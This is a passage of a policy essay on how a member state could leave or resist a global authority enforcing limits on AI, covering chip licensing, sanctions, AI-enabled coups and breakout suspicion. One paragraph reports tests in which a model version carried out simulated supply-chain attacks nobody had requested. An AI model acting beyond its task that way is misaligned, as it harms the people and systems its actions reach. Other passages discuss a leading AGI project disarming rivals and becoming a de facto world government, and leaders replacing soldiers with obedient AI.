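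The limit on clusters of chips might cover a member's drones. Scher and colleagues count chips in the same place as one cluster, and they limit its memory to 1,280 gigabytes as well as limiting its speed. Suppose each drone carries a small AI computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. If those computers counted as AI chips, 81 drones in one warehouse would exceed the limit, and the member would have to declare the warehouse and admit monitors. The technical body would pass the address to the United States and China, because the draft requires it to share everything it learns with both. Scher and colleagues surely did not intend this, and they say their definitions need more work. But a member would want an exception for weapons in the text before it signed.

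Intelligence agencies need larger models to translate intercepted messages and search satellite pictures. Members could run existing models in monitored data centres, but monitors might ask them to declare what the chips were doing and repeat some of the work as a check. The draft allows lighter and more automated checks at sites that matter to national security. If only powerful members could negotiate these lighter checks, the authority would learn most about the weakest members' intelligence services.

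Network security is harder still, because a member's engineers need the same models for finding flaws as intruders do. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute tested an early version in a simulation, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs, this version completed an attack that nobody had requested, corrupting software in order to reach the targets that relied on it. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

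These restrictions keep the tools from criminals, but they also let a company in California, or its government, decide which countries' defenders get the best help. Other countries can fall back on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58 on its general index. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed that its own open-weight model scored 46.3, ahead of the other open models. A general score is only a loose guide to cyber skill. Finke puts Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, about seven months behind American ones.

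Recent progress also undermines an assumption behind the limits on training, that no one has yet trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues thought it crucial to stop before that happened, since otherwise an agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how they make them. In August 2025, they judged that existing models could not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, though it used its own models to estimate that share. An agreement signed now might have to monitor what members do with the AI they already have, including the AI that protects their military networks.

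### Does better AI help the attacker or the defender?

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the same technology can help attackers at one level of investment and defenders at another. For example, when two armies are small, the defender cannot cover the whole border, so growth on both sides gives the attacker more troops to send through the gaps. Once the defender has filled the gaps, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

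Garfinkel and Dafoe think software may follow the same pattern. Suppose a network has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search for them. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw the defender has missed. If both are equally likely to find any given flaw, and their searches are independent, the attacker's chance of getting in rises and then falls as both get better at searching.

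| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9 per cent |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the defender repairs every flaw it finds in time, which real organisations often fail to do. But they suggest that the timing of a freeze on AI could hurt defenders. If current models find about half the flaws, stopping there would leave both sides at the level where attackers do best. A member could partly make up for this by running its existing models for longer, since the proposal by Scher and colleagues limits training much more tightly than use. It could also search its own software for flaws before an intruder saw it.

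When both sides' AI improves equally, the defender benefits only once each side finds more than half the flaws. When the attacker's AI improves faster, the defence can fail. If the authority's AI finds 95 per cent of flaws and the member's finds 50 per cent, the authority is almost certain to get in. If those figures are reversed, the authority's chance of getting in falls to 22 per cent. An authority with better AI is therefore a greater danger to a member than powerful AI that both of them have.

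Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to speed up the technologies that favour defence. His examples in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) include secure software, protection against epidemics and infrastructure that works without a central supplier. He argues that free self-government tends to be easier in places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, similarly proposed automated defences in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These "active shields" could stop dangerous machines without being useful for attack. In later essays, he has argued that AI could let countries build defensive systems quickly and on a large scale.

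Scher and colleagues accept that defence may eventually beat attack in some fields. Engineers may one day secure all critical computer systems, for example, but AI will probably be able to attack those systems before they do. They also expect superintelligence to produce new kinds of weapon, and think it very likely that at least one will be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

Their reply is a strong argument against relying on defence to protect humanity, but a weaker one against relying on it to protect a member's exit. Humanity has to survive every attack by anyone with a dangerous enough weapon, while a member that leaves only has to deter one opponent from one kind of attack. Secure networks and short-range drones might do that even if nobody can defend against an engineered plague. Buterin's programme could therefore help members to leave while the authority enforced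 a ban on the weapons that defence cannot stop.

### A ban that keeps the leaders ahead

If superintelligence were banned, the authority would have none to use against a member that left. This is the ban's main advantage for members, because they would face AI of roughly the kind they already knew, and could prepare for it.

A ban would still not make members equal. It would stop the leading countries from moving further ahead, but it would also stop the others from catching up. If the agreement took effect today, the United States would keep the best closed models, and a country without its own AI companies would keep the best open ones, which are seven months behind. While development continues, that country can expect to reach the current level of the closed models within the year, but a ban that lasted for decades could keep it behind for all that time.

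Retraining would help the weaker countries only a little, because a member could use only 10²³ operations to improve an old model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, probably used several times that many to turn its V3 model into R1, which reasons much better. Scher and colleagues give totals of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, including V3's training, but these figures are rounded, so the difference is approximate.

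The power to make exceptions could widen the gap. The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body, so they could allow each other large training runs that they refused to everyone else. They would also gain the most from lighter checks on military data centres. Their rivalry offers some protection, because each would worry about what the other did with an exception. A member could ask for more protection, such as a rule that any exception for one government's armed forces applies to all, and places for smaller countries on the teams that inspect American and Chinese military sites.

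### A coalition that holds superintelligence

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a monopoly instead, in which a coalition of governments would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as unfinished work that the group does not plan to pursue, but the proposal is unusually specific about who would control what.

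The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. All countries that kept to the rules would share 10 per cent, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies could not vote.

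Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These would include what goals to give the AI, when to release a model and how to enforce the agreement. Trying to suppress an exit would probably count as enforcement, so the United States would need the agreement of five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block the attempt.

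The draft treaty attached to the proposal doesn't require the founders' agreement, only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale and the votes attached to those shares lapsed, 78 votes would remain. The 52 American votes would be exactly two-thirds of them, enough to meet the requirement alone. A country thinking of joining should insist on the version that also requires the founders' agreement.

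Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American seizure of the project. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founding country's leader would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the models' weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

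These safeguards would work best before the project succeeded. A shutdown switch is a serious threat while the AI is still in a few known buildings, but it is much less useful once the AI has designed weapons or trained a successor somewhere else. The weights also have to be readable inside the machines that run the model, and half of those machines would be in the United States. Only the founders would hold the safeguards, so a country that joined later would have neither a switch nor a part of the key.

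Under the proposal, any country outside the project that does not train above 10²⁷ without permission, and does not attack members, would share in the profits, be able to buy access to some of the AI, and receive a promise that the project will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A former member that kept to these rules would presumably qualify. This comes close to letting a country leave the authority while remaining bound by the ban. However, the country would be relying on a promise from the only body that had superintelligence.

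Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how much power that body might have. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might soon be able to raise its own army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then be a de facto world government. Forethought calls this speculative, and it depends on how fast and how concentrated the progress is. If it happened, territorial defence would not help. Mines and trained reservists inflict heavy losses on an invader with similar technology, but this opponent's technology would be generations ahead.

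Partly for this reason, Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary. Governments would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says that Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. The most important decisions also needed some votes from other countries. A permanent agreement, negotiated from 1969 and in effect from 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent and moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself by 1979.

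The United States did give up control on schedule, which is encouraging, but communications satellites gave it no power to dictate the terms. Other countries could refuse to build ground stations, and by the 1970s some were setting up satellite systems of their own. A project with superintelligence might need nothing from its partners five years later. The other founders would have most bargaining power before AGI, when the project still needed their chips, money and scientists, so they would do better to settle the permanent terms then. Forethought favours waiting because it expects people to design a better world government after more thought and with AI's help. It may be right, but a better design will not help the weaker members if the strongest one can refuse it.

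### Enforcement without soldiers

A government that wants to force a country back into the authority needs people to do it, and those people can refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even dictators depend on others to stay in power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of several South Korean military commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the full Forethought report behind the forum summary, warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer need human supporters.

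The report is mainly about coups inside a country, but the argument applies at least as well to a global authority. The authority's soldiers would come from many countries, and some might be from the member it was attacking. Their reluctance to attack it would be one of that member's best protections.

The earlier model of suppression shows how much safety a member could lose if machines replaced the authority's soldiers. A member worth 100 to the authority was safe when the authority had a 50 per cent chance of success, because it expected to gain 50 and lose 60. Suppose 40 of that 60 came from dead soldiers and their families' anger, and that the chance of success would have been 60 per cent if there had been no risk of troops refusing to fight. If machines replaced the soldiers and added 10 to the cost of equipment, the authority would expect to gain 60 and lose 30, so it would attack.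 To be safe again, the member would have to cut the chance of success below 30 per cent. It would need much stronger defences even if the machines' only military advantage over soldiers was their obedience.

AI could also reduce the number of people needed to hold a country after an invasion. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million. At that rate, an authority would need more than 280,000 officers, as well as many informers, to watch a member with 50 million people. Software that transcribes calls, reads messages and recognises faces could do much of this work with a small fraction of the staff. Such software doesn't require superintelligence, so a ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose would allow it.

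Civilian resistance of the kind Sharp proposed would be weakened most. Protesters cannot persuade an autonomous drone to change sides, and a strike would only inconvenience an authority whose machines can run the ports and factories.

Machines have weaknesses that soldiers do not. A defender may be able to jam them, deceive them or break into their software. The machines also still need people to repair and supply them, and some of those people might refuse. An authority that could produce everything it wanted with AI would have less need of a member's tax and labour, so it might be readier to let the member leave. But it would be no less afraid that other members would follow, or that the former member was building something forbidden.

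Members could demand that people remain in charge of the authority's forces, with crews drawn from many countries and a person approving every use of a weapon. This rule would be difficult to check in practice, because a drone that waits for a person's approval before firing looks exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

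## Could a member keep running if it were cut off?

The authority might be able to bring a member back without soldiers or machines, by blocking its payments, switching off its satellite links and refusing to sell it spare parts or AI chips. A member with excellent minefields and air defences might still give in because its factories and hospitals could no longer work.

### Control of the hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how ordinary commerce creates this kind of power. Money, information and goods move through networks, and new users tend to join the banks, exchanges and companies that already have the most connections, so a few of these become hubs that are very hard to avoid. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In Drezner's definition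 (2020, *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*), the aim is a bargaining advantage over others in the same system.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to search SWIFT's records for terrorist finance. SWIFT found the subpoenas hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Restoring their access became a central Iranian demand in the nuclear talks that ended in 2015.

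Farrell and Newman doubt that either the United States or the European Union alone could easily have forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012. But when the United States threatened new sanctions in 2018, SWIFT removed Iranian banks again over the European Union's objections. Dividing control of a hub between two governments therefore gives limited protection if one of them can frighten the people who run it.

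Russia was better prepared than Iran. The European Union removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022 and others later, but at first spared the two that handled most payments for gas. Russia already had its own card network and messaging system, and it found new buyers for its oil. Its economy shrank slightly in 2022 and grew in the next two years.

A government also needs laws that let it use a hub. The United States could collect data from the internet companies on its soil, but according to Farrell and Newman it had few legal ways to order them to shut a country out. An authority's founding treaty could likewise forbid it to disconnect members from payments or communications. Like the right to leave, this ban would protect members only while the authority obeyed it. The authority would have jurisdiction over every hub in the world.

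### Services that a supplier can switch off

Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, to connect its units and guide some of its drones. In September 2022, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to occupied Crimea for a naval drone attack. In February 2026, SpaceX limited service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones. The change helped Ukraine, but SpaceX could cut off Ukrainian units in the same way.

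A dispute over one email account shows how hard it can be to establish who cut off a service. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email. Heise online's *Criminal Court* reported that critics were calling for alternatives to American software. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. But a spokesperson had described "the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Another Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, later told British MPs that the court, "not Microsoft", had turned off the account. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament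 to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company then asked Parliament to correct the record.

Whoever made the decision, Khan lost the account after a foreign government put him on a list. According to heise online, Microsoft has since concluded that it only provides a platform and that customers must decide which employees may use it. This argument would help a member's government only if American officials accepted it.

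Suppliers can also cut off services for their own reasons. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after a newspaper published allegations about an Israeli military unit.

Weapons can depend on a supplier for years after the sale. In March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and politicians in several allied countries asked whether it could also disable the F-35 fighters they had bought. The Pentagon office that manages the F-35 denied that the aircraft has a "kill switch". The United States would have little need for one, because the F-35 depends on American software updates, data files about enemy radars and a shared pool of spare parts. Without them, a fleet would quickly become less effective, and more of its aircraft would become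 unusable each month. Canada ordered a review of its purchase, and Portugal's defence minister expressed doubts about choosing the F-35.

### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known count of economic sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, found that 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 succeeded, about a third. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went through those 40 and accepted only five as successes.

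| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| A trade dispute, not a political one | 6 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Pape also removed 30 of the 115 cases as duplicates or as other kinds of economic conflict. Five of the remaining 85 were successes, or 6 per cent. Three of the five concerned small matters, such as the location of Canada's embassy in Israel.

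Elliott disputed the recount, arguing that sanctions often work together with force, so a count limited to cases where they worked alone will find few successes. Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the study to 174 cases and again put the success rate at about a third. Both this count and Pape's include some cases where a threat alone was enough, such as American and Canadian pressure on South Korea in the 1970s to cancel a plant for extracting plutonium. But both probably omit threats made and obeyed in private.

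Pape's standard is the right one for judging whether sanctions can replace war, but it is less reassuring to a member that wants to leave, because the authority could use sanctions and force together. Pape distinguishes sanctions, which are meant to change a government's mind, from economic warfare, which is meant to weaken its army. A cut-off that failed to persuade a member could still leave its troops short of fuel during an invasion.

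Biafra declared independence from Nigeria in 1967. By the figures Pape uses, Nigeria's sanctions took 15.2 per cent of Biafra's national product, and he counts them as a failure because Biafra did not give in. But the blockade caused a terrible famine, and the Nigerian army conquered the weakened territory in January 1970. Rhodesia, whose white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965, lost 13 per cent and held out until 1979. It had friendly neighbours for most of that time, and Britain never invaded.

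Pape found no significant relation between how much damage sanctions did and whether they succeeded. In eight of his cases the target lost at least 4.6 per cent of its national product, and only the two with the smallest losses gave in. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to suffer, that modern governments are good at finding substitutes, and that rulers can push the losses onto groups without power, as in Rhodesia, where black incomes fell while white living standards rose. A demand to give up independence affects a country's territory, security and regime, and he expects sanctions to work best on minor issues that affect none of these.

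### A cut-off with no way round it

No coalition has closed every route into a country. Rhodesia imported oil through South Africa. Iraq, under United Nations sanctions from 1990, smuggled oil out through its neighbours. Iraq still lost 48 per cent of its national product for more than five years, yet it did not yield. This is Pape's best evidence that a tighter cut-off might fail too.

A worldwide authority could go further than the coalition against Iraq. Few or no outside governments would be left to trade with the departing member, and the authority could prosecute any bank, shipping company or software firm that helped it. Pape's two victims with smaller losses were Nepal, which had bought anti-aircraft guns from China against India's wishes, and Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds. Pape left Lesotho among the unclear cases because South Africa was also sending in commandos. Both countries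 were landlocked and depended on the country punishing them. A member that left the authority would be in a similar position even if it had a long coast.

Smuggling would continue, since shortages raise the price of whatever gets through, and governments that sympathised with the member might make little effort to stop it. The authority would have to police its other members' ports as well as the departing member's. Smuggling would still be harder than trade. Smugglers can carry fuel and medicines across a border, but a satellite link or a software licence needs a supplier willing to keep it running.

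The authority might try a cut-off even if it expected to fail. In the earlier model, where keeping the member was worth 100, a 6 per cent chance of success would justify any cut-off that made the authority lose less than 6. The member therefore has to plan for one even if Pape is right about the odds.

### What would a member have to provide for itself?

| Need | What could keep it going | What would run short |
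|---|---|---|
| Power | Home generation, stored fuel, a grid that can run alone | Large transformers and turbine parts |
| Food | Farms, grain stores, rationing | Fertiliser, animal feed, diesel |
| Payments | A domestic system for cards and transfers; cash | Foreign currency and credit |
| Communications | Domestic exchanges, data centres and radio links | Undersea cable capacity, software updates |
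| Satellites | National satellites; navigation beacons on the ground | Launches and replacements |
| Munitions | Stocks and factories | Ingredients for explosives; drone motors and batteries |
| Computing | Stored chips and downloaded models | New chips |

Many countries could meet the first three needs. In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the electricity grid they had shared with Russia, ran alone for about a day as a test, and then joined continental Europe's grid. The project took years and cost about €1.6 billion. Finland stores enough grain for about nine months. When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in 2022, their cards kept working inside the country because a national system had handled domestic payments since 2015.

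Communications would be harder for small and remote countries to maintain. Farrell and Newman note that about 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of internet traffic between continents, and that a ship's anchor cut two of them in 2008, disrupting much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. A member could keep its domestic internet working if the necessary servers were inside the country. To replace Starlink, it would need its own satellites, which most countries could not afford. The European Union expects its planned network of about 290 satellites to cost €10.6 billion and to start full service around 2030.

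Territorial defence has supply problems too. Ukraine's drone makers have relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, and Europe's ammunition makers have bought most of their cotton fibre for gun propellant from China. A member could store these supplies more cheaply than it could make them all. In the few cases that Pape counted as successes or could not classify, the target gave in after 14 months on average, so a year's supplies would be the minimum, and two years' supplies would be much safer.

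### Who can switch off the chips?

Computing is the hardest need for a member to meet alone. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. Three companies in South Korea and the United States supply most of the fast memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that no state has the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips within its borders. They suggest that governments could deliberately keep it that way, so that no state or bloc could make such chips alone.

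A member with enough chips could be safe for a while if nobody could disable them from abroad. Nvidia denied in the summer of 2025 that its chips had kill switches, after Chinese regulators questioned it about security risks. But some proposals for enforcing AI agreements would add something similar. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a design, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, in which each AI chip would have a second processor beside it in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block it from doing forbidden work.

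It could also require an operating licence, a coded permission that must be renewed. A departing member's safety would depend on who issues the licence.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a member's chips |
|---|---|
| Only the authority issues licences | The authority |
| Several states must all approve each licence | Any one of those states |
| A licence from any one of several states is enough | Those states, only if all refuse |
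| Fixed rules, which change only by joint signature | Nobody acting alone; the chips refuse forbidden work everywhere |

Suppose five states hold keys, and each is 30 per cent likely to support an unjust attempt to cut off a member. If any one of them can stop the member's chips, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will. If any one of them can license the chips, all five would have to refuse, and the chance of that is about 0.2 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so the true gap would be smaller, though still large. A member that held one of the five keys could license its own chips.

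The same rule would make it harder to stop a real violator. If each of the five were 90 per cent likely to refuse a licence to a member building forbidden AI, all five would refuse only 59 per cent of the time. Fixed rules could reduce this problem, since the chips would block forbidden work whoever licensed them. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a guaranteed minimum, under which small clusters could run anything and some approved uses, such as running models that inspectors had found safe, would always be available. A member could then leave and keep its civilian AI, while its chips continued to enforce the ban.

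This proposal comes closer than most to what a departing member needs, but nobody has yet built it to the required standard. Aarne and Petrie admit that chips may not be able to detect whether a calculation is dangerous, because the danger often depends on how people use the result. They warn that a hidden flaw in the licence system could let one bloc restrict another's chips, and that a state which secretly evaded the rules could pull ahead while everyone else's chips were still restricted. They also discuss putting such processors in military drones. A member should be very reluctant to agree to that, because having its drones lock during a war would be worse than never having bought them.

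### How long would a stockpile last?

A member that expected to lose its supply of new chips could buy spares in advance. If 9 per cent of its working chips failed each year and it couldn't repair them, the share still working after *t* years would be 0.91 to the power *t*, and half would be left after about seven years and four months. Meta's chips would have failed at roughly that rate while it trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 if every fault in a chip or its memory had been permanent, so the 9 per cent figure may be pessimistic.

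The stockpile loses its relative value much sooner if the authority keeps getting better chips. Suppose it has the same number of chips, always of the newest type, and each year's chips are 30 per cent faster.

| Years after the cut-off | Member's chips still working | Member's computing power relative to the authority's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 2 | 83 per cent | 49 per cent |
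| 5 | 62 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 10 | 39 per cent | 3 per cent |

To have 10,000 working chips after five years, the member would have to start with about 16,000. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the extra 6,000 would cost nearly $190 million, which a medium-sized country could afford. But no affordable number of spares would let the member keep up with the authority for a decade.

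If a member that was cut off had slower chips than its rivals, the harm would depend on what it used them for. A chip that guides air defences or runs a hospital's software works just as well when someone else has a faster one. But relative computing power matters a great deal in a contest between intruders and defenders of computer networks. A ban on research into better chips would help the member avoid falling further behind, provided the ban also bound the authority. However, limits on the number of chips members may hold could prevent it from buying spares, and inspectors would know where any spares were.

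### What governments have bought so far

Several governments have started to pay for AI computing under their own control.

| Government | Programme | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each | A €20 billion fund, with private money to be added |
| Canada | A public supercomputer and support for domestic data centres | C$2 billion, and about C$0.9 billion more in the 2025 budget |
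| India | Subsidised access to more than 38,000 chips, and Indian models | About $1.2 billion over five years |
| South Korea | Chips for public use, national models and other AI projects | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) in the 2026 budget |
| Britain | A unit to support domestic AI companies | Up to £500 million |

These sums are small compared with what American companies spend. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Milward put Microsoft's latest investment in Britain alone at about £23 billion. The public programmes also buy mainly Nvidia chips, so governments control the buildings and the software but not the chip supply. The programmes would still help after a cut-off, because a government that owns the chips can decide which services keep running.

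Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, asked Milward whether Britain should worry about Microsoft being so deeply embedded in its government. Milward answered that "the infrastructure we build in the UK is not on wheels". But a data centre in Britain can still stop working if its owner withdraws the software or the staff who run it. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French data to the American government.

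Replacing office software is much cheaper than replacing chips. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in 2025. The state expected to spend €9 million on further changes in 2026 and to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees. The International Criminal Court also decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package. A member of a global authority could take such steps early without alarming anyone, because they wouldn't help it build forbidden weapons.

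### Would a cut-off hurt the authority too?

Many liberal scholars of international relations think interdependence discourages coercion. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected that global networks would have several hubs and that any one country's advantages would shrink with time. Nye later argued that states whose economies and computer networks are entangled have a reason not to attack one another, because the attacker would also damage itself. Farrell and Newman reply that the networks they studied became more centralised.

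A cut-off would also take a much larger share of income from a small member than from the rest of the world. Suppose a member produces 2 per cent of the world's output, and a cut-off would cost each side the equivalent of 40 per cent of the member's output. The member would lose 40 per cent of its income, and the rest of the world would lose about 0.8 per cent. The prospect of losing ordinary trade would therefore do very little to deter the authority from cutting a member off, unless many members left together or refused to take part in the cut-off.

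A member that supplies something hard to replace is in a much stronger position. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets made from them, and some car factories abroad had to stop production. In a truce that autumn, the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended some export controls, while China suspended its newest restrictions for a year. The European Union likewise exempted Russia's gas banks from its early sanctions because it needed the gas. Even a small country like the Netherlands could seriously harm an authority that needed new chips, by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines.

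But a supplier's power fades as its customers find substitutes, and few members have anything like ASML. Preparing for a cut-off by making everything at home also weakens the deterrent, because the member then buys little from others and sells them little they would miss. A more promising plan is to store enough essentials to last a year or two and keep trading normally, so that the member can wait while losses abroad build up. A member with a product nobody else can make would also have to guard the factory, since the authority might find it easier to seize the factory than to do without the product.

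## How could an authority tell an exit from a breakout?

From outside, a member that guards its factories, stockpiles fuel and closes its airspace looks much the same whether it wants to be left alone or wants time to finish a bomb. Air defences protect weapons plants as well as hospitals, and closed borders keep out inspectors as well as saboteurs. Factories that need no foreign parts can supply an army during a blockade, but they can also supply a weapons programme that exporters can't stop by withholding parts.

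One such precaution is building underground. In November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that Iran had built underground sites because the United States and Israel threatened to attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). That would be a good reason for a government with peaceful aims, but a government secretly building a weapon would have the same reason and could give the same explanation.

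### How much suspicion is too much?

The earlier model compared *p* × *V*, the authority's chance of success times the member's value to it, with the expected cost, *C*. Fear of a breakout adds a term, *qH*, where *q* is the probability that the departing member will build a forbidden capability and *H* is the harm the authority expects if it does. The authority now suppresses the departure when *p* × (*V* + *qH*) exceeds *C*. The numbers are again only illustrative.

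The member whose defences made it safe had *p* at 0.5, *V* at 100 and *C* at 60. If *H* is 1,000, the authority attacks that member once *q* passes 2 per cent. The table shows how much suspicion the authority would tolerate if the member had stronger defences or the feared weapon did a different amount of harm.

| Authority's chance of success | Harm of 500 | Harm of 1,000 | Harm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
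| 50 per cent | 4 per cent | 2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 28 per cent | 14 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| 10 per cent | Any suspicion | 50 per cent | 5 per cent |

Stronger defences make the authority more tolerant, but they can also make it more suspicious, because it sees less of what happens behind them. Defences also help less as the feared harm grows. If the authority thinks a breakout could cause human extinction, a member that would defeat nine invasions out of ten could still be invaded if the authority sees just over a 5 per cent chance that it is breaking out. An authority that only wants the member back can also pretend to be suspicious, and hardly any government could prove that the chance of its building a weapon is below 2 per cent.

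The expulsion of inspectors is weaker evidence of a weapons programme if innocent members also have reason to expel them. Suppose 5 per cent of departing members are building a weapon, and all of these expel the inspectors. If 60 per cent of the innocent ones do the same, because they fear that inspectors will pick out targets, an expulsion raises the probability that a departing member is building a weapon only from 5 to 8 per cent. If innocent members had less to fear and only 10 per cent of them expelled inspectors, the probability would rise to 34 per cent. Inspections that are safe for the member would therefore also give the authority better information.

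### North Korea's two withdrawals

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and say what the events are. Only North Korea has used the article.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspection until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to see two sites that American intelligence had identified. North Korea refused, and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The next year, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the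 promise of two power reactors, and it did so.

That deal collapsed late in 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Finke notes that it blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution.

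Many governments have never accepted that North Korea validly left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They can argue that a suspended notice lapses, so North Korea had to give a new three months' notice, and that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. But no court ruled on the question, and the other parties avoided a formal decision. Even on the strictest reading, the withdrawal would have taken effect after three months, well before North Korea first tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty, which it has not done.

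The authority in the model would have been right to suspect North Korea, but outside powers had good reason not to attack. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, and American planners expected a war to cause enormous casualties. The conventional forces that deterred an attack gave North Korea time to build a bomb. Much of that artillery would fail the tests for territorial defence because it threatened a neighbour's capital. But deep bunkers and a large army would also have protected Yongbyon from an invasion.

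The opposite mistake happened in Iraq in the same months. United Nations inspectors returned there in November 2002 and by March 2003 had found no active weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, partly because Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons. Iraq's defences were far weaker than North Korea's, and this did more than the evidence to determine which country was attacked.

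### What becomes of the inspectors and the equipment?

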